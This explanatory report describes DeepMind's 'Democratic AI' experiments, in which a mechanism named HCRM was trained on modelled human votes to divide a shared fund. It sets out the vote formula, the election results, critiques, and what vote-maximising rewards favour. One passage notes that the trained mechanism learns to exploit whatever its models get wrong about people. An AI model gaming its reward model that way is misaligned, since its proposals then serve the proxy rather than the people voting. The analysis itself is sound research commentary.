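# Human votes as a training signal for AI-proposed policies

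## How votes can train an AI that proposes rules for a group

An AI system can learn from a group's votes which rules to propose for that group. The system offers a rule, such as a way of dividing money. People live under the rule for a while and vote on it, and training adjusts the system so that its later proposals win more votes. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published two experiments of this kind in 2022, both with groups of four people who played an economic game for real money.

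### Four people and one fund

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) used an investment game that lasts ten rounds. At the start of each round, every player receives an endowment of coins. One player, the head player, gets 10, and the three tail players each get the same amount, between 2 and 10. Each player privately decides how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund is multiplied by 1.6, and someone then has to divide it.

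Suppose the endowments are 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins, and everyone contributes everything. The 16 coins become 25.6. An equal split gives each player 6.4 coins, which more than triples what the tail players had but leaves the head player 3.6 coins worse off than if they had kept their money. A split in proportion to contributions gives the head player 16 coins and the others 3.2 each, so everyone gains 60 percent and the gap between rich and poor widens. A third rule pays people by the fraction of their endowment they contribute, so giving 2 coins out of 2 counts as much as giving 10 out of 10. This matches the equal split when everyone contributes everything, but not when some players contribute a smaller fraction than others. People disagree about which of these rules is fair. The AI has to find a rule that the players will vote for, which may be none of these three.

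Economists use the word "mechanism" for a rule like this, which turns what people in a group do into what each of them receives. Mechanism design is the study of how to choose mechanisms that bring about a desired result. The Nobel Prize organisation's *Popular information* credits Leonid Hurwicz with starting the field, and Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson with refining it. Choosing a mechanism is difficult because people know things about their own wishes that the designer does not, and may gain by misreporting them. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review by members of the same research group, gives the example of a sealed-bid auction. If the winner pays the winning bid, buyers have a reason to bid less than the item is worth to them, but if the winner pays the second-highest bid, a rational buyer does best by bidding honestly.

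Under an equal split, the investment game is a social dilemma, a situation in which each person gains by holding back although everyone would be better off if all contributed. A coin put into the fund becomes 1.6 coins, but the contributor gets back only 0.4 and so loses 0.6, while the other three players receive 1.2 between them. Koster and colleagues found that real players' contributions fell over the rounds when the fund was split equally. The rule for dividing the fund therefore also affects how much there is to divide.

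### Learning by reward and learning by imitation

In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more of it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that observes the room's temperature, switches the heater on or off, and earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. At first it switches at random, but after many attempts it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold. The function from what a system observes to what it does is called its "policy". To avoid confusion with public policy, this report calls that function an "RL policy" and what the AI offers to people a "proposal". In the investment game, the system observes endowments and contributions, its action is a set of four shares of the fund, and its reward is votes.

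Reinforcement learning needs many attempts. Koster and colleagues updated their system 10,000 times and simulated 1,024 games for each update, or more than ten million games in total. A session with real people took 20 to 30 minutes, so the team trained the system on virtual players, neural networks that stand in for people. The virtual players were trained by imitation learning, in which a network learns from records of what people did to predict what they would do next. Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) chose this method for *HCMD-zero*, the second of the DeepMind experiments, because it requires no theory of what people want. They did not want to assume that players were trying to maximise their earnings, or that people vote with the same goals they have when they play.

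### From choices to scores

The standard way to turn votes between two options into a reward comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train simulated robots and AI video-game players on tasks whose rewards were hard to write down. They showed paid contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which clip was better. A neural network learned to predict the answers, and its predictions served as the reward. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

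Chatbot developers later adopted the same approach. As Lambert describes it, they train a language model to respond to users' questions, collect people's choices between pairs of answers, fit a reward model to those choices, and then adjust the language model to score well on the reward model. RLHF is now one of several training stages, alongside reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

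The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry formula. It gives each option a hidden score *r* and sets the probability that a person prefers A to B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

With equal scores, the probability is one half. A lead of 1 point raises it to about 73 percent, and a lead of 2 points to about 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues compare the result to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

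The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, so the scores cannot show whether people like both options or detest both. Using the formula also doesn't require believing that people have such numbers in their heads. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the formula as a local approximation to a more complicated process of judgement. Christiano and colleagues had to adjust it by assuming that raters answer at random 10 percent of the time, because people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

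Combining many people's choices into a single set of scores also involves a political assumption, because the fitting procedure determines how their disagreements are resolved, even if nobody chose that method. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes the pooled score as the product of a hidden aggregation rule, a rule that turns many people's preferences into one result. In an election, by contrast, the aggregation rule is public. Under majority rule, each person has one vote and the option with more votes wins.

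### From two games to a trained mechanism

Training a mechanism on votes takes five steps, and some information about what people want drops out at each.

The same four people play one game under one mechanism and then a second game under another. Nobody describes the mechanisms to them, so they must work out from their payments how each one behaves. Balaguer and colleagues explain that they did not simply ask people what they wanted because a game has far too many possible situations to ask about each. But ten rounds cover only a few of those situations. If everybody in a group contributes generously, the players never find out how the mechanism treats someone who gives nothing. A player in a stingy group may also blame the mechanism for the behaviour of the other three.

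Then each player votes for one of the two games, which reduces ten rounds of contributions, payments and reactions to a single choice. The vote doesn't record the player's reasons or how strongly they felt, so a slight preference for one mechanism counts as much as outrage at the other. Players also had to pick one of the games, whereas Christiano's contractors could mark two clips as equally good or as impossible to compare.

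Next, the researchers build models of the people. The virtual players predict contributions, and a vote model predicts which of two mechanisms a person will choose. Koster and colleagues had noticed in pilot studies that the best predictor of a vote was the player's payout relative to endowment. Their vote model adds up these relative payouts over a game and puts the difference between the two games into a logistic curve:

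$$P(\text{vote for A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.4\,(\text{payout}_A - \text{payout}_B)}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with 1.4 times the relative payout as the score. A player whose payouts under A exceed those under B by one full endowment has about an 80 percent chance of voting for A. Balaguer and colleagues instead trained a small network to learn the score from the whole record of the game, including what the other players gave and received. When a person votes against a profitable mechanism because it treated somebody else badly, the simpler formula can only model that vote as noise.

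The virtual players have a different weakness, which Tacchetti and colleagues call a paradox. Designing a good mechanism requires good models of how people respond to it, but the models were trained on records of people responding to other, possibly worse, mechanisms. Imitation also does poorly when a whole group switches from one pattern of behaviour to another. Tacchetti and colleagues give the example of the telephone, which few people want until enough others have one.

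With the models in place, reinforcement learning adjusts the mechanism to raise the number of predicted votes, averaged over the simulated games. No humans take part in this step. Only the number of votes counts, so a mechanism that always loses the same player's vote can score as well as one that loses a different player's vote each time. The mechanism also learns to exploit whatever the models get wrong about people.

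For that reason, in the last step, people who had no part in the training play under both the trained mechanism and a rival, then vote between them. In the study by Koster and colleagues, the trained mechanism, called the Human Centred Redistribution Mechanism (HCRM), won a majority against each of three standard ways of sharing. Such a vote is a much stronger test than a high score in simulation, but it shows only that people preferred one mechanism to a particular rival. It cannot show how either would have fared against something that was not on the ballot. The researchers can then add the new records to the old ones, improve the models and repeat the whole sequence.

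### How this differs from rating a chatbot

Much of this sequence resembles training a chatbot, with votes in place of ratings. It differs in three ways, and the first matters most for the engineering.

A mechanism changes the behaviour it later has to respond to. In standard RLHF, Lambert notes, the questions come from a fixed collection, and the model's answer to one doesn't affect the next. In the investment game, what a player receives in one round affects what that player contributes in the next. Balaguer and colleagues point out that if the mechanism takes too much from the head player to win the votes of the other three, who usually have smaller endowments, the head player stops contributing and little is left to hand out. They also saw the effect in their data, where player models trained on early games predicted behaviour less and less accurately as the mechanism changed.

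The outcome also binds people who voted against it. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's answer can ignore it or ask again, but a rule for sharing a fund applies to all four players. In Balaguer's experiment, the majority's choice governed a third game for everyone. Koster and colleagues used a lottery instead: a mechanism with three of the four votes had a 75 percent chance of governing the final rounds, which removed any reason to vote strategically. A company that pools its raters' choices into one chatbot model also overrules some of them, though this is harder to see.

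Finally, the voters have a stake in the result. Christiano's contractors compared clips of robots that would never affect them, after reading a one- or two-sentence description of the task. The players in the investment game earned money according to how they fared, and their votes helped decide the mechanism under which they would earn more. Balaguer and colleagues say that participants had "skin in the game". A stake gives people a reason to vote carefully but also to vote for their own gain, so a vote is weaker evidence of what someone thinks is fair than a disinterested judgement would be. This difference is also shrinking, because chatbot companies now collect choices from ordinary users about answers that those users actually wanted.

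### The case for votes, and who decides

Koster and colleagues argue that voting relieves researchers, who may be biased or unrepresentative of the wider population, of the burden of choosing the AI's objective, such as making the group as rich or as equal as possible. The designers of the AI Economist, a system that learned to set taxes in a simulated economy, chose the objective themselves. According to Tacchetti and colleagues, they told it to maximise productivity multiplied by equality. That goal is defensible, but somebody else might have given equality twice the weight or none. The reward in the DeepMind experiments contains no term for productivity or equality, so players' concern for equality can affect it only through their votes.

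This is a real advantage, but it mostly shifts the researchers' choices to other parts of the process. Someone must still design the game and write the vote model. Tacchetti and colleagues acknowledge that someone must also decide which people to sample and how to combine their preferences, and that simple majority rule can override legitimate minority views. They also concede that training on votes captures only a limited version of democracy, since it leaves out deliberation, institutions and political leadership.

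Koster and colleagues write that their results do not support "AI government", in which machines make policy without human intervention. They present the method as a way to design mechanisms that might be beneficial, and they rely on an old distinction in the study of bureaucracy, that experts may develop a policy but putting it into effect remains the job of elected representatives. Tacchetti and colleagues likewise speak of AI systems that propose new arrangements. They mention the fear of an "algocracy", in which machines set society's rules, and report that researchers in the field do not consider such mechanisms ready for real-world use.

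In the experiments, the AI did more than propose rules. HCRM itself divided the fund in every round, and people voted only after they had played under it. For the AI's role to end at proposing, people need to be able to examine a proposal before they adopt it, and a neural network that distributes money is hard to examine. Koster and colleagues took a step towards this by designing their system without memory of earlier rounds. The resulting mechanism responds only to what players contribute in the current round, relative to what they have, so it can be drawn as a two-dimensional chart and described in words. People could then debate the rule, amend it or reject it without giving a machine control of the fund.

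## Training an AI to win votes on how money is shared

Koster and colleagues tested whether an AI could produce a rule that people would vote for over three others. They took those three from old arguments about how a society should divide what its members produce together.

### Three ways to share 27.2 coins

These are the three rules from the earlier example. The researchers called the equal split "strict egalitarian", the split in proportion to contributions "libertarian", and payment according to the fraction of the endowment each person contributed "liberal egalitarian". The liberal egalitarian rule rests on the principle that people should be held responsible for their choices but not for how much they started with.

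Suppose the head player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while the three tail players have 4 coins each and contribute them all. The 17 coins in the fund become 27.2. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the head player receives one seventh of the fund and each tail player receives two sevenths, because the head player gave half of their coins and the tail players gave all of theirs. The head player also keeps the 5 coins they did not contribute.

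| Rule | Paid to head player | Paid to each tail player | Head player ends with | Each tail player ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 | 13.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 | 8.9 | 7.8 |

If contributions were fixed, as they are in the table, the tail players should vote for the liberal egalitarian rule. But a head player who understood that rule would change their contribution, because giving nothing would have left them with 10 coins at the end of the round, compared with 8.9 for giving 5 and 8.8 for giving all 10. If the head player does stop contributing, the fund shrinks to 19.2 coins and each tail player gets 6.4, no more than the libertarian rule would have paid them.

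Real players behaved much like this in a first experiment, where Koster and colleagues recorded the contributions of 756 people under all three rules. Under the libertarian rule, which returns 1.6 coins to players for every coin they contribute, the head player's contributions rose over the ten rounds. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, tail players with 2 or 4 coins quickly learned to contribute, but the head player's contributions stayed flat and were lower when the other three players had less.

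### Picking an opponent for training

A vote is a choice between two mechanisms, so the AI needed a rival to train against. The team looked for the strongest one it could find in a larger family of rules that contains all three. Two numbers between 0 and 1 define each member of the family. The number *w* sets how far a player's payment depends on their own contribution and how far on the other players' average. The number *v* sets whether contributions count as coins or as fractions of the endowment. The payment to player *i* is

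$$y_i = v\,y_i^{\text{rel}} + (1-v)\,y_i^{\text{abs}}$$

$$y_i^{\text{abs}} = 1.6\,[\,w\,c_i + (1-w)\,\bar{c}_{-i}\,]$$

$$y_i^{\text{rel}} = 1.6\,\frac{C}{P}\,[\,w\,\rho_i + (1-w)\,\bar{\rho}_{-i}\,]$$

Here *c* is a player's contribution in coins, *ρ* is that contribution divided by the endowment, and a bar marks the average over the other three players. *C* and *P* are the group's totals of *c* and *ρ*, so multiplying by *C/P* converts fractions back into coins. Setting *w* = 1 and *v* = 0 gives the libertarian rule, and *w* = 1 and *v* = 1 gives the liberal egalitarian rule. With *w* = 1/4, each player's own contribution counts as much as anyone else's, so the result is an equal split for any *v*.

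The team ran the contest between these rules on virtual players. Each is a small recurrent network, which carries information from one round to the next. After every round it takes in all four players' endowments, contributions and payments, and produces a probability for each number of coins it might contribute next. The team trained these networks on roughly 4,000 pilot records and checked them on the games of another 384 people. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), the preprint of the study, adds that the check included groups whose tail players had 6 or 8 coins, two levels of inequality that were missing from the training games.

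In the tournament, every sampled rule faced every other, and the liberal egalitarian rule won. It took about 65 percent of the simulated votes against rules that ignored a player's own contribution (*w* = 0), but only 53 percent against the libertarian rule and just under 51 percent against a rule halfway between the two. The researchers found no cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the family had a clear winner, though its lead was thin. They used that winner as HCRM's rival in training. HCRM did not face an equal split or the libertarian rule in its final training, so any success against those two would have to carry over from training against the liberal egalitarian rule.

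### Training without memory

HCRM is a graph network. It treats the four players as points, links every pair, and applies the same calculation at every point and along every link. If two players swap places, their payments swap and nothing else changes, so the network cannot learn to favour a particular seat. It can learn to treat a player with 10 coins differently from one with 4, because its inputs for each player are the endowment, the current contribution and the ratio between them. It returns four positive shares that add up to 1, which means it always pays out the whole fund.

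The team also counted HCRM's lack of memory as a gain in privacy, since it cannot keep a record of anyone's past behaviour. But it also means HCRM has to treat a player who has given nothing for nine rounds the same as one who has given nothing once.

Each training update paired 512 simulated games under HCRM with 512 under the liberal egalitarian rule. With four players per game, this produced 2,048 simulated votes. Training maximised *J*, the expected number of votes for HCRM in a group of four, averaged across the pairs. The simulated tail players had eight different endowments between 2 and 10 coins, and this broader range made HCRM less likely to fit only a few special cases.

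To raise *J*, the algorithm has to work out how a small change in the shares would affect the votes. Part of the effect is direct: a player who receives more is more likely to vote for HCRM. But payments also change what players contribute in the next round, and therefore how much there is to share. Ordinary calculus cannot follow that second effect, because players contribute whole coins and a whole number can't change by a tiny amount. The probability of each contribution can, however, so the algorithm works with that instead:

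$$S = J + \bot(J)\sum_{i}\sum_{t=2}^{10}\log p\big(\bot(c_i^t)\big)$$

The symbol ⊥ means that the computer treats what follows as a constant when it calculates how *S* changes. The researchers subtracted the average score from *J*, so games with more votes than average count as positive and the others as negative. The sum pushes HCRM towards payments that make the contributions in positive games more likely and those in negative games less likely. The sum starts at round 2 because nobody has been paid before their first contribution. Without this term, training could not account for the damage done when a head player receives too little and stops contributing to the fund.

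### The elections

Participants came from two crowdsourcing platforms and lived in the United Kingdom or the United States. They began with ten practice rounds under an equal split. They then played ten rounds under "referee A" and ten under "referee B", one of which was HCRM, and voted for one of the two. Finally, they played four more rounds under a referee chosen by a lottery weighted by the group's votes. The researchers varied the order of the two referees between groups. Each group kept the same endowments throughout, and its tail players each had 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins, depending on the condition. In the most unequal of these five conditions, the Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same) was 0.38, which the team compares to the level in Russia.

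Koster and colleagues report that HCRM won all three contests. It received 513 of 776 votes (66.2 percent) against the strict egalitarian rule, 450 of 740 (60.8 percent) against the libertarian rule, and 951 of 1,744 (54.5 percent) against the liberal egalitarian rule. They had recruited more people for the last contest because the simulations predicted a close result. Votes within each group of four were not independent, because the players had just shared a game. The team allowed for this in its statistical tests, and even the narrowest win was well beyond what chance would explain.

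The way the screen displayed payments may have contributed to HCRM's margin over an equal split. In every round, players saw what an equal split would have paid them next to what they received "after" the referee's actions. Under the strict egalitarian rule, the two amounts were identical, so that referee appeared to do nothing for ten rounds. The team ran extra groups with a block of libertarian play after the practice rounds, in case the practice had made an equal split seem normal. Players in those groups still preferred HCRM, but this doesn't show how they would have voted if the screen had displayed both referees' payments without the equal-split comparison.

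The contest with the liberal egalitarian rule is the most informative, and its result depended heavily on inequality. HCRM won 64.5 percent of the vote when all four players had 10 coins, but only 46.0 percent (162 of 352 votes) when the tail players had 2 coins. (The preprint gives 162 of 372, or 43.5 percent, but only 352 fits the published total of 1,744.) The researchers found no reliable difference between the mechanisms in the two most unequal conditions taken together. Ten thousand rounds of optimisation therefore brought no improvement on a simple rule where inequality was greatest. The preprint suggests this is because the liberal egalitarian rule was already the best available in simulations of that condition.

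At the other extreme, where every player starts with 10 coins, the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules are identical, because a player who contributes twice as many coins as another also contributes twice the fraction of their coins. HCRM won about six votes in ten against each rule in that condition, so the study in effect made the same comparison twice and got about the same result.

Koster and Balaguer (2022), who led the study, also counted the votes of head and tail players separately. The table gives the percentage of each group that voted for HCRM.

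| Coins per tail player | Against strict egalitarian: tail / head | Against libertarian: tail / head | Against liberal egalitarian: tail / head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67 / 27 | 81 / 20 | 41 / 61 |
| 4 | 81 / 40 | 85 / 11 | 49 / 60 |
| 6 | 70 / 41 | 72 / 30 | 57 / 63 |
| 8 | 68 / 72 | 70 / 26 | 56 / 40 |
| 10 | 71 / 71 | 60 / 66 | 65 / 62 |

When endowments were unequal, HCRM beat the libertarian rule because of the tail players' votes. Only 32 of 147 head players chose HCRM, which is unsurprising because the libertarian rule lets them keep the whole return on their own contributions. More surprisingly, head players in the most unequal groups preferred an equal split to HCRM by 27 votes to 10. This is probably because an equal split pays a head player a quarter of the fund even if they contribute nothing, and HCRM does not.

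Against the liberal egalitarian rule, the pattern reverses. In the two most unequal conditions, about 60 percent of head players voted for HCRM, while most tail players voted for its rival. So HCRM was not simply the mechanism that took the most from the rich player to benefit the other three. Compared with the rule it had trained against, it seems to have gained votes from head players and lost some from tail players. The individual percentages for head players are rough, because each is based on only 32 to 43 people in the first two contests and 82 to 93 in the last, giving typical errors of about 8 and 5 points respectively. The 40 percent figure for head players whose companions had 8 coins is out of line with the figures around it, and nothing in the experiment's design explains it.

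### What HCRM pays for

HCRM mostly follows the liberal egalitarian idea and pays people by the fraction of their endowment they contribute, but it adds a penalty for contributing too little. Koster and colleagues found that players got almost nothing back unless they contributed about half of what they had. In the worked example above, the head player who gave 5 coins out of 10 would have been right at that threshold. HCRM therefore helps people who start with little but penalizes those who contribute only a small share of what they have. The researchers point out that no single school of thought about fair shares recommends quite that mixture.

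HCRM penalizes players for giving less than the rest of the group. It always pays out the whole fund, so whatever it withholds from one player goes to the others. Because it applies the same calculation to everyone, four players with equal endowments who contribute equal amounts must each get a quarter of the fund, whether they each gave 9 coins or 1. According to the preprint, this relative penalty gives head and tail players a strong incentive to compete to contribute more.

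Tacchetti and colleagues report that in groups where everyone had 10 coins, HCRM paid generous contributors even more than the libertarian rule would have. Fully informed players who only want money should not need the extra reward, since getting back 1.6 coins for every coin contributed is reason enough to contribute everything. Tacchetti and colleagues suggest that it helped real players, who knew nothing about the mechanism in advance, learn sooner that contributing pays. If that is right, HCRM appealed to players partly because it was easy to learn within ten rounds. People who could read the rule before playing would have less to learn and might see less reason to prefer it. Koster and colleagues leave open whether players would have behaved differently if someone had explained the mechanisms to them.

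HCRM may also be harder to explain than its two-dimensional chart suggests. The chart shows how much of the fund goes to the head player, given what the head player and the tail players contribute. Koster and colleagues averaged over the three tail players to draw it, so it cannot show what happens to one tail player who gives 1 coin while the other two give 4. Those players would want to know that before they agreed to the rule. A verbal summary, such as "pay by the fraction contributed, and withhold from people who give less than half", only approximates HCRM, and the people in these elections voted on HCRM itself.

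The same group later tested such an approximation in a different game. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained a mechanism to maximise players' earnings, studied how it behaved, and then wrote a simple formula that behaved much like it. The formula worked about as well and was more popular with players. This is encouraging for using AI systems to suggest rules that people then write down and run themselves, although the mechanism was not trained to win votes.

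Players' opinions of HCRM should be treated with some caution. After voting, players answered questions about the two referees and rated HCRM as more transparent and predictable than the strict egalitarian rule, even though no rule is more predictable than an equal split. The researchers partly acknowledge this problem, describing the answer as perhaps incongruous. Players who liked a referee probably rated it highly on everything.

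### Training on players who only want money

Collecting thousands of human games is expensive, and it would be unnecessary if people played only to earn as much as possible, because a computer can simulate such players without human data. To test whether the human games were needed, Koster and colleagues trained a second mechanism in the same way as HCRM, but with "rational players" in place of the imitations of people.

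As Koster and colleagues describe them in the preprint, each rational player has a number *g*, called its generosity, which sets its contribution:

$$c_i = \frac{e_i}{1 + \exp(-g_i)}$$

where *e* is the endowment. A player with *g* = 0 contributes half, and higher values bring the contribution closer to the full endowment. After each round, the player moves *g* in the direction that would have increased its own earnings if the others had kept their contributions the same:

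$$g_i^{t+1} = g_i^t + \alpha_i\,\frac{\partial}{\partial g_i^t}\left(y_i^t + e_i - c_i^t\right)$$

The expression in brackets is what the player ends the round with, and *α* is how fast that player adjusts. Rational players know exactly how the mechanism works, which real players never did. The researchers gave the rational and virtual players the same vote formula, derived from human data, so the comparison concerns how people play, and the rational mechanism still relied partly on human data.

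The team asked 736 new people to vote between the two mechanisms, and 421 (57.2 percent) chose HCRM. When endowments were unequal, the rational mechanism paid very little to the head player and almost everything to the tail players, who cast three of every four votes. Real head players soon stopped contributing, and groups earned less in total than under HCRM. With equal endowments, the two mechanisms behaved almost identically, and the vote was close to a tie, with 47.9 percent for HCRM.

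Koster and colleagues conclude that human data may be crucial for this kind of design, and write that the head player's withdrawal hurt everyone, including tail players. The separate counts by Koster and Balaguer support this only in part. In the four unequal conditions, 71 percent of head players preferred HCRM, compared with 56 percent of tail players. Where tail players had just 2 or 4 coins, they split almost evenly, with 106 of 219 voting for HCRM, so HCRM's lead in those groups came from the head players. These tail players may have earned less than they could have, but they didn't see the rational mechanism as clearly worse.

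The experiment also tested only one alternative to human data, the rational players, who care only about their own earnings in the current round. A researcher could invent simulated players who resent unfair treatment, or who plan several rounds ahead, without recording any human games, and a mechanism trained on them might have done better. The result does rule out the assumption that short-sighted self-interest is a good enough model of people when some of them start much richer than others.

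### A person in the referee's chair

Finally, the team tested whether people could do the AI's job. It recruited 61 former players as referees, who decided in every round how to divide the fund among four other players. According to the preprint, their preparation took 30 to 60 minutes. The referees completed a tutorial and a 14-question quiz, then practised on three ten-round games with virtual players, learning after each game how many votes they had won. When they retook the quiz, they answered about 95 percent of the questions correctly. They earned £2 for every vote from a real player.

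Another 244 people played one game under a human referee and one under HCRM, with endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4. They didn't know which referee was human. Because people take time to decide, the researchers delayed HCRM's decisions, which ended up taking about 40 seconds each, compared with 33 for the human referees. HCRM won 62.4 percent of the votes, a result that speed can't explain. By Koster and Balaguer's count, it had the support of 69 percent of tail players and 45 percent of head players.

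The human referees' payments depended less on what people contributed than HCRM's did. The referees were reluctant to leave the head player with very little, and they under-rewarded tail players who contributed generously from a small endowment. One advantage they had over HCRM was that they could remember who had held back in earlier rounds.

Koster and colleagues call the referees a strong baseline because they brought a lifetime's experience of fair and unfair treatment. That seems generous, since HCRM had trained on millions of simulated games and the referees had practised on a handful. A better comparison may be the liberal egalitarian rule, which came from people who had time to think about the problem in general. In groups with the same endowments, HCRM won only 52 percent of the vote against that rule. This suggests that the one-sentence rule would also have beaten the human referees,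 although no vote was held between them. The experiment shows that HCRM is better than briefly trained amateurs at dividing money round by round, but it is weaker evidence that an AI can design rules better than people can.

### How far the result reaches

The team called its approach "Democratic AI". In *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022) object to the name. They describe the study as experimental economics combined with machine learning, and argue that democracy is more than majority voting, a point Tacchetti and colleagues later conceded. Among the features of democracy the critics find missing are organisations that speak for particular groups and public argument in which people may change their minds. The investment game allowed neither, because players could not talk to each other. The objection doesn't change the vote counts, but it does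 affect how to interpret them, because a rule that wins a silent vote after ten rounds might lose if the head player had first argued against it, or win by more if the tail players had argued for it.

The study's voters were also unusual. They were online workers from two rich countries who played anonymously in short sessions and earned at most £8. The computer assigned their endowments at random, so neither the head player's 10 coins nor the tail players' 2 reflected anything they had done. People who believe they deserve their wealth may vote differently about sharing it. The poorer players were also always in the majority, so HCRM's success is weak evidence of how it would do in groups where most people are well off.

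The game also has no lasting consequences, since a player who loses everything in one round starts the next with a full endowment. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues give this kind of simplification as a reason for their later study. In their game, four people draw on a common pool that shrinks unless they return enough to it, and a player who receives nothing has nothing to return. One of the rules they tested resembles the libertarian one, since it allocates money in proportion to what each person returned in the previous round. That principle gives everyone a reason to contribute in the investment game, but in the shared-pool game, players who fell behind received less, could return less, and so received less again. Koster and colleagues report that none of the 40 groups that played under that rule reached the final round with all four players still taking part.

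## What a vote measures and what the AI ends up maximising

People voted on the final version of HCRM only after its training had ended. During training, its reward came from the vote formula, which depends only on how much more a player receives from the fund, relative to endowment, under one mechanism than under the other. The formula produced about 20 million simulated votes in total, but HCRM could not learn anything about voters that the formula leaves out.

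### What one more coin is worth

Let *x* be a player's lead under A, measured in endowments, where *y* is a payment from the fund and *e* is the endowment:

$$x = \sum_{t=1}^{10} \frac{y_t^A - y_t^B}{e}, \qquad P = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-1.4\,x)}$$

The slope of the curve at any point is 1.4 *P*(1 − *P*), and one extra coin raises *x* by 1/*e*. The coin therefore adds roughly this much to the expected number of votes:

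$$\frac{1.4\,P(1-P)}{e}$$

For a player who is equally likely to vote either way, *P*(1 − *P*) is one quarter, so the coin adds 0.35/*e* votes. That is 0.175 votes if the player has 2 coins per round and 0.035 if the player has 10. When both players are about equally likely to vote either way, a coin paid to the poorer one adds five times as many votes.

| Chance of voting for A | Votes gained per coin, endowment 2 | Votes gained per coin, endowment 10 |
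|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.175 | 0.035 |
| 80% | 0.112 | 0.022 |
| 95% | 0.033 | 0.007 |
| 99% | 0.007 | 0.001 |

An extra coin does little to change the vote of a player who is almost certain to vote either for the AI's policy or for the rival's. A player with 2 coins reaches the 95 percent row when the AI's policy pays them only about 4 coins more than the rival's over the whole game. After that, the next coin gains slightly more votes on average if it goes to an undecided player with 10 coins. Training therefore leads the AI to give money to players whose votes are still open. Which votes are open depends on the rival, because *x* measures the lead over whatever the rival pays.

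These figures leave out the effect of payments on later contributions, which gave HCRM a reason not to send everything to the tail players.

The division by endowment matters much more than the slope of 1.4, because it sets the five-to-one ratio between players' weights. Near a tie, a steeper curve multiplies every player's weight by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same. This may be why Koster and colleagues got similar mechanisms from a wide range of slopes.

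The formula also ignores the coins that players keep. Suppose a head player keeps all 10 coins in every round under A, but under B contributes all 10 and gets 8 back. The player ends the game 20 coins poorer under B, yet the formula treats a vote for B as almost certain because it compares payments of 80 coins with payments of zero. More generally, each coin contributed to the fund adds 1.6 coins to payments but only 0.6 to the group's wealth, so HCRM's reward overstated the benefit of contributions. Contributing did make groups richer, so the error may have done little harm, but it could be one reason why HCRM pays so little to players who contribute little.

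Maximising the expected number of votes also differs from maximising the chance of winning. A mechanism that is certain of two players' votes and has a 30 percent chance of winning each of the other two would average 2.6 votes and get at least three votes 51 percent of the time. A mechanism that has an 85 percent chance with each of three players and no chance with the fourth would average slightly fewer votes, 2.55, but get at least three 61 percent of the time. An AI that learned to win majorities would prefer the second mechanism, even though the fourth player would never vote for it.

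In the experiment the two goals coincided, because each vote added 25 percentage points to a mechanism's chance of being picked in the lottery for the final rounds. But if a group adopts the majority's choice, the designers have to decide which goal to train for.

### Seeking votes and maximising welfare

Economists studied the effects of vote-seeking long before anyone trained an AI to seek votes. In probabilistic voting theory, two candidates compete by making offers to voters. Neither can be sure how anyone will vote, but a better offer to a voter raises the chance of winning that person's vote, as in the vote formula.

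Suppose both candidates make the same offer, so that each voter is equally likely to choose either one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a slight change to one candidate's offer changes that candidate's expected votes by a quarter of the total change in the voters' scores. A candidate who wants votes will therefore make any small change that raises the total. The competition can settle on a shared offer only where no such change remains, so candidates who want only votes end up maximising the sum of the scores, which is a measure of the voters' welfare.

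That measure depends on how benefits are converted into scores. In the formula of Koster and colleagues, the score is proportional to payout divided by endowment, so the sum weights each player's payout by 1/*e*. Coughlin and Nitzan arrived at a different measure in *Electoral outcomes with probabilistic voting and Nash social welfare maxima* (1981). They assumed a very close relation between voters' preferences and their choice probabilities, and proved that competition leads to the outcome with the highest "Nash-type" social welfare. This measure, named after John Nash's theory of bargaining, multiplies people's benefits instead of adding them. A product can arise, for example, if a voter who would get a benefit of *U*<sub>A</sub> from one candidate and *U*<sub>B</sub> from the other chooses A with probability *U*<sub>A</sub>/(*U*<sub>A</sub> + *U*<sub>B</sub>). This is the Bradley–Terry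 formula with the logarithm of the benefit as the score, and maximising a sum of logarithms is the same as maximising a product.

The two measures can lead to very different payments. With a fixed fund of 16 coins and endowments of 10, 2, 2 and 2, the weighted total is highest when the head player gets nothing, because each coin adds 0.5 if it goes to a tail player and only 0.1 if it goes to the head player. The product of the four payments is highest when everyone gets 4 coins, and it falls to zero if anyone gets nothing. The voters are the same in both cases, but the assumption about how their votes respond to money is different. With logarithms, the first coin a person receives gains far more support than the tenth.

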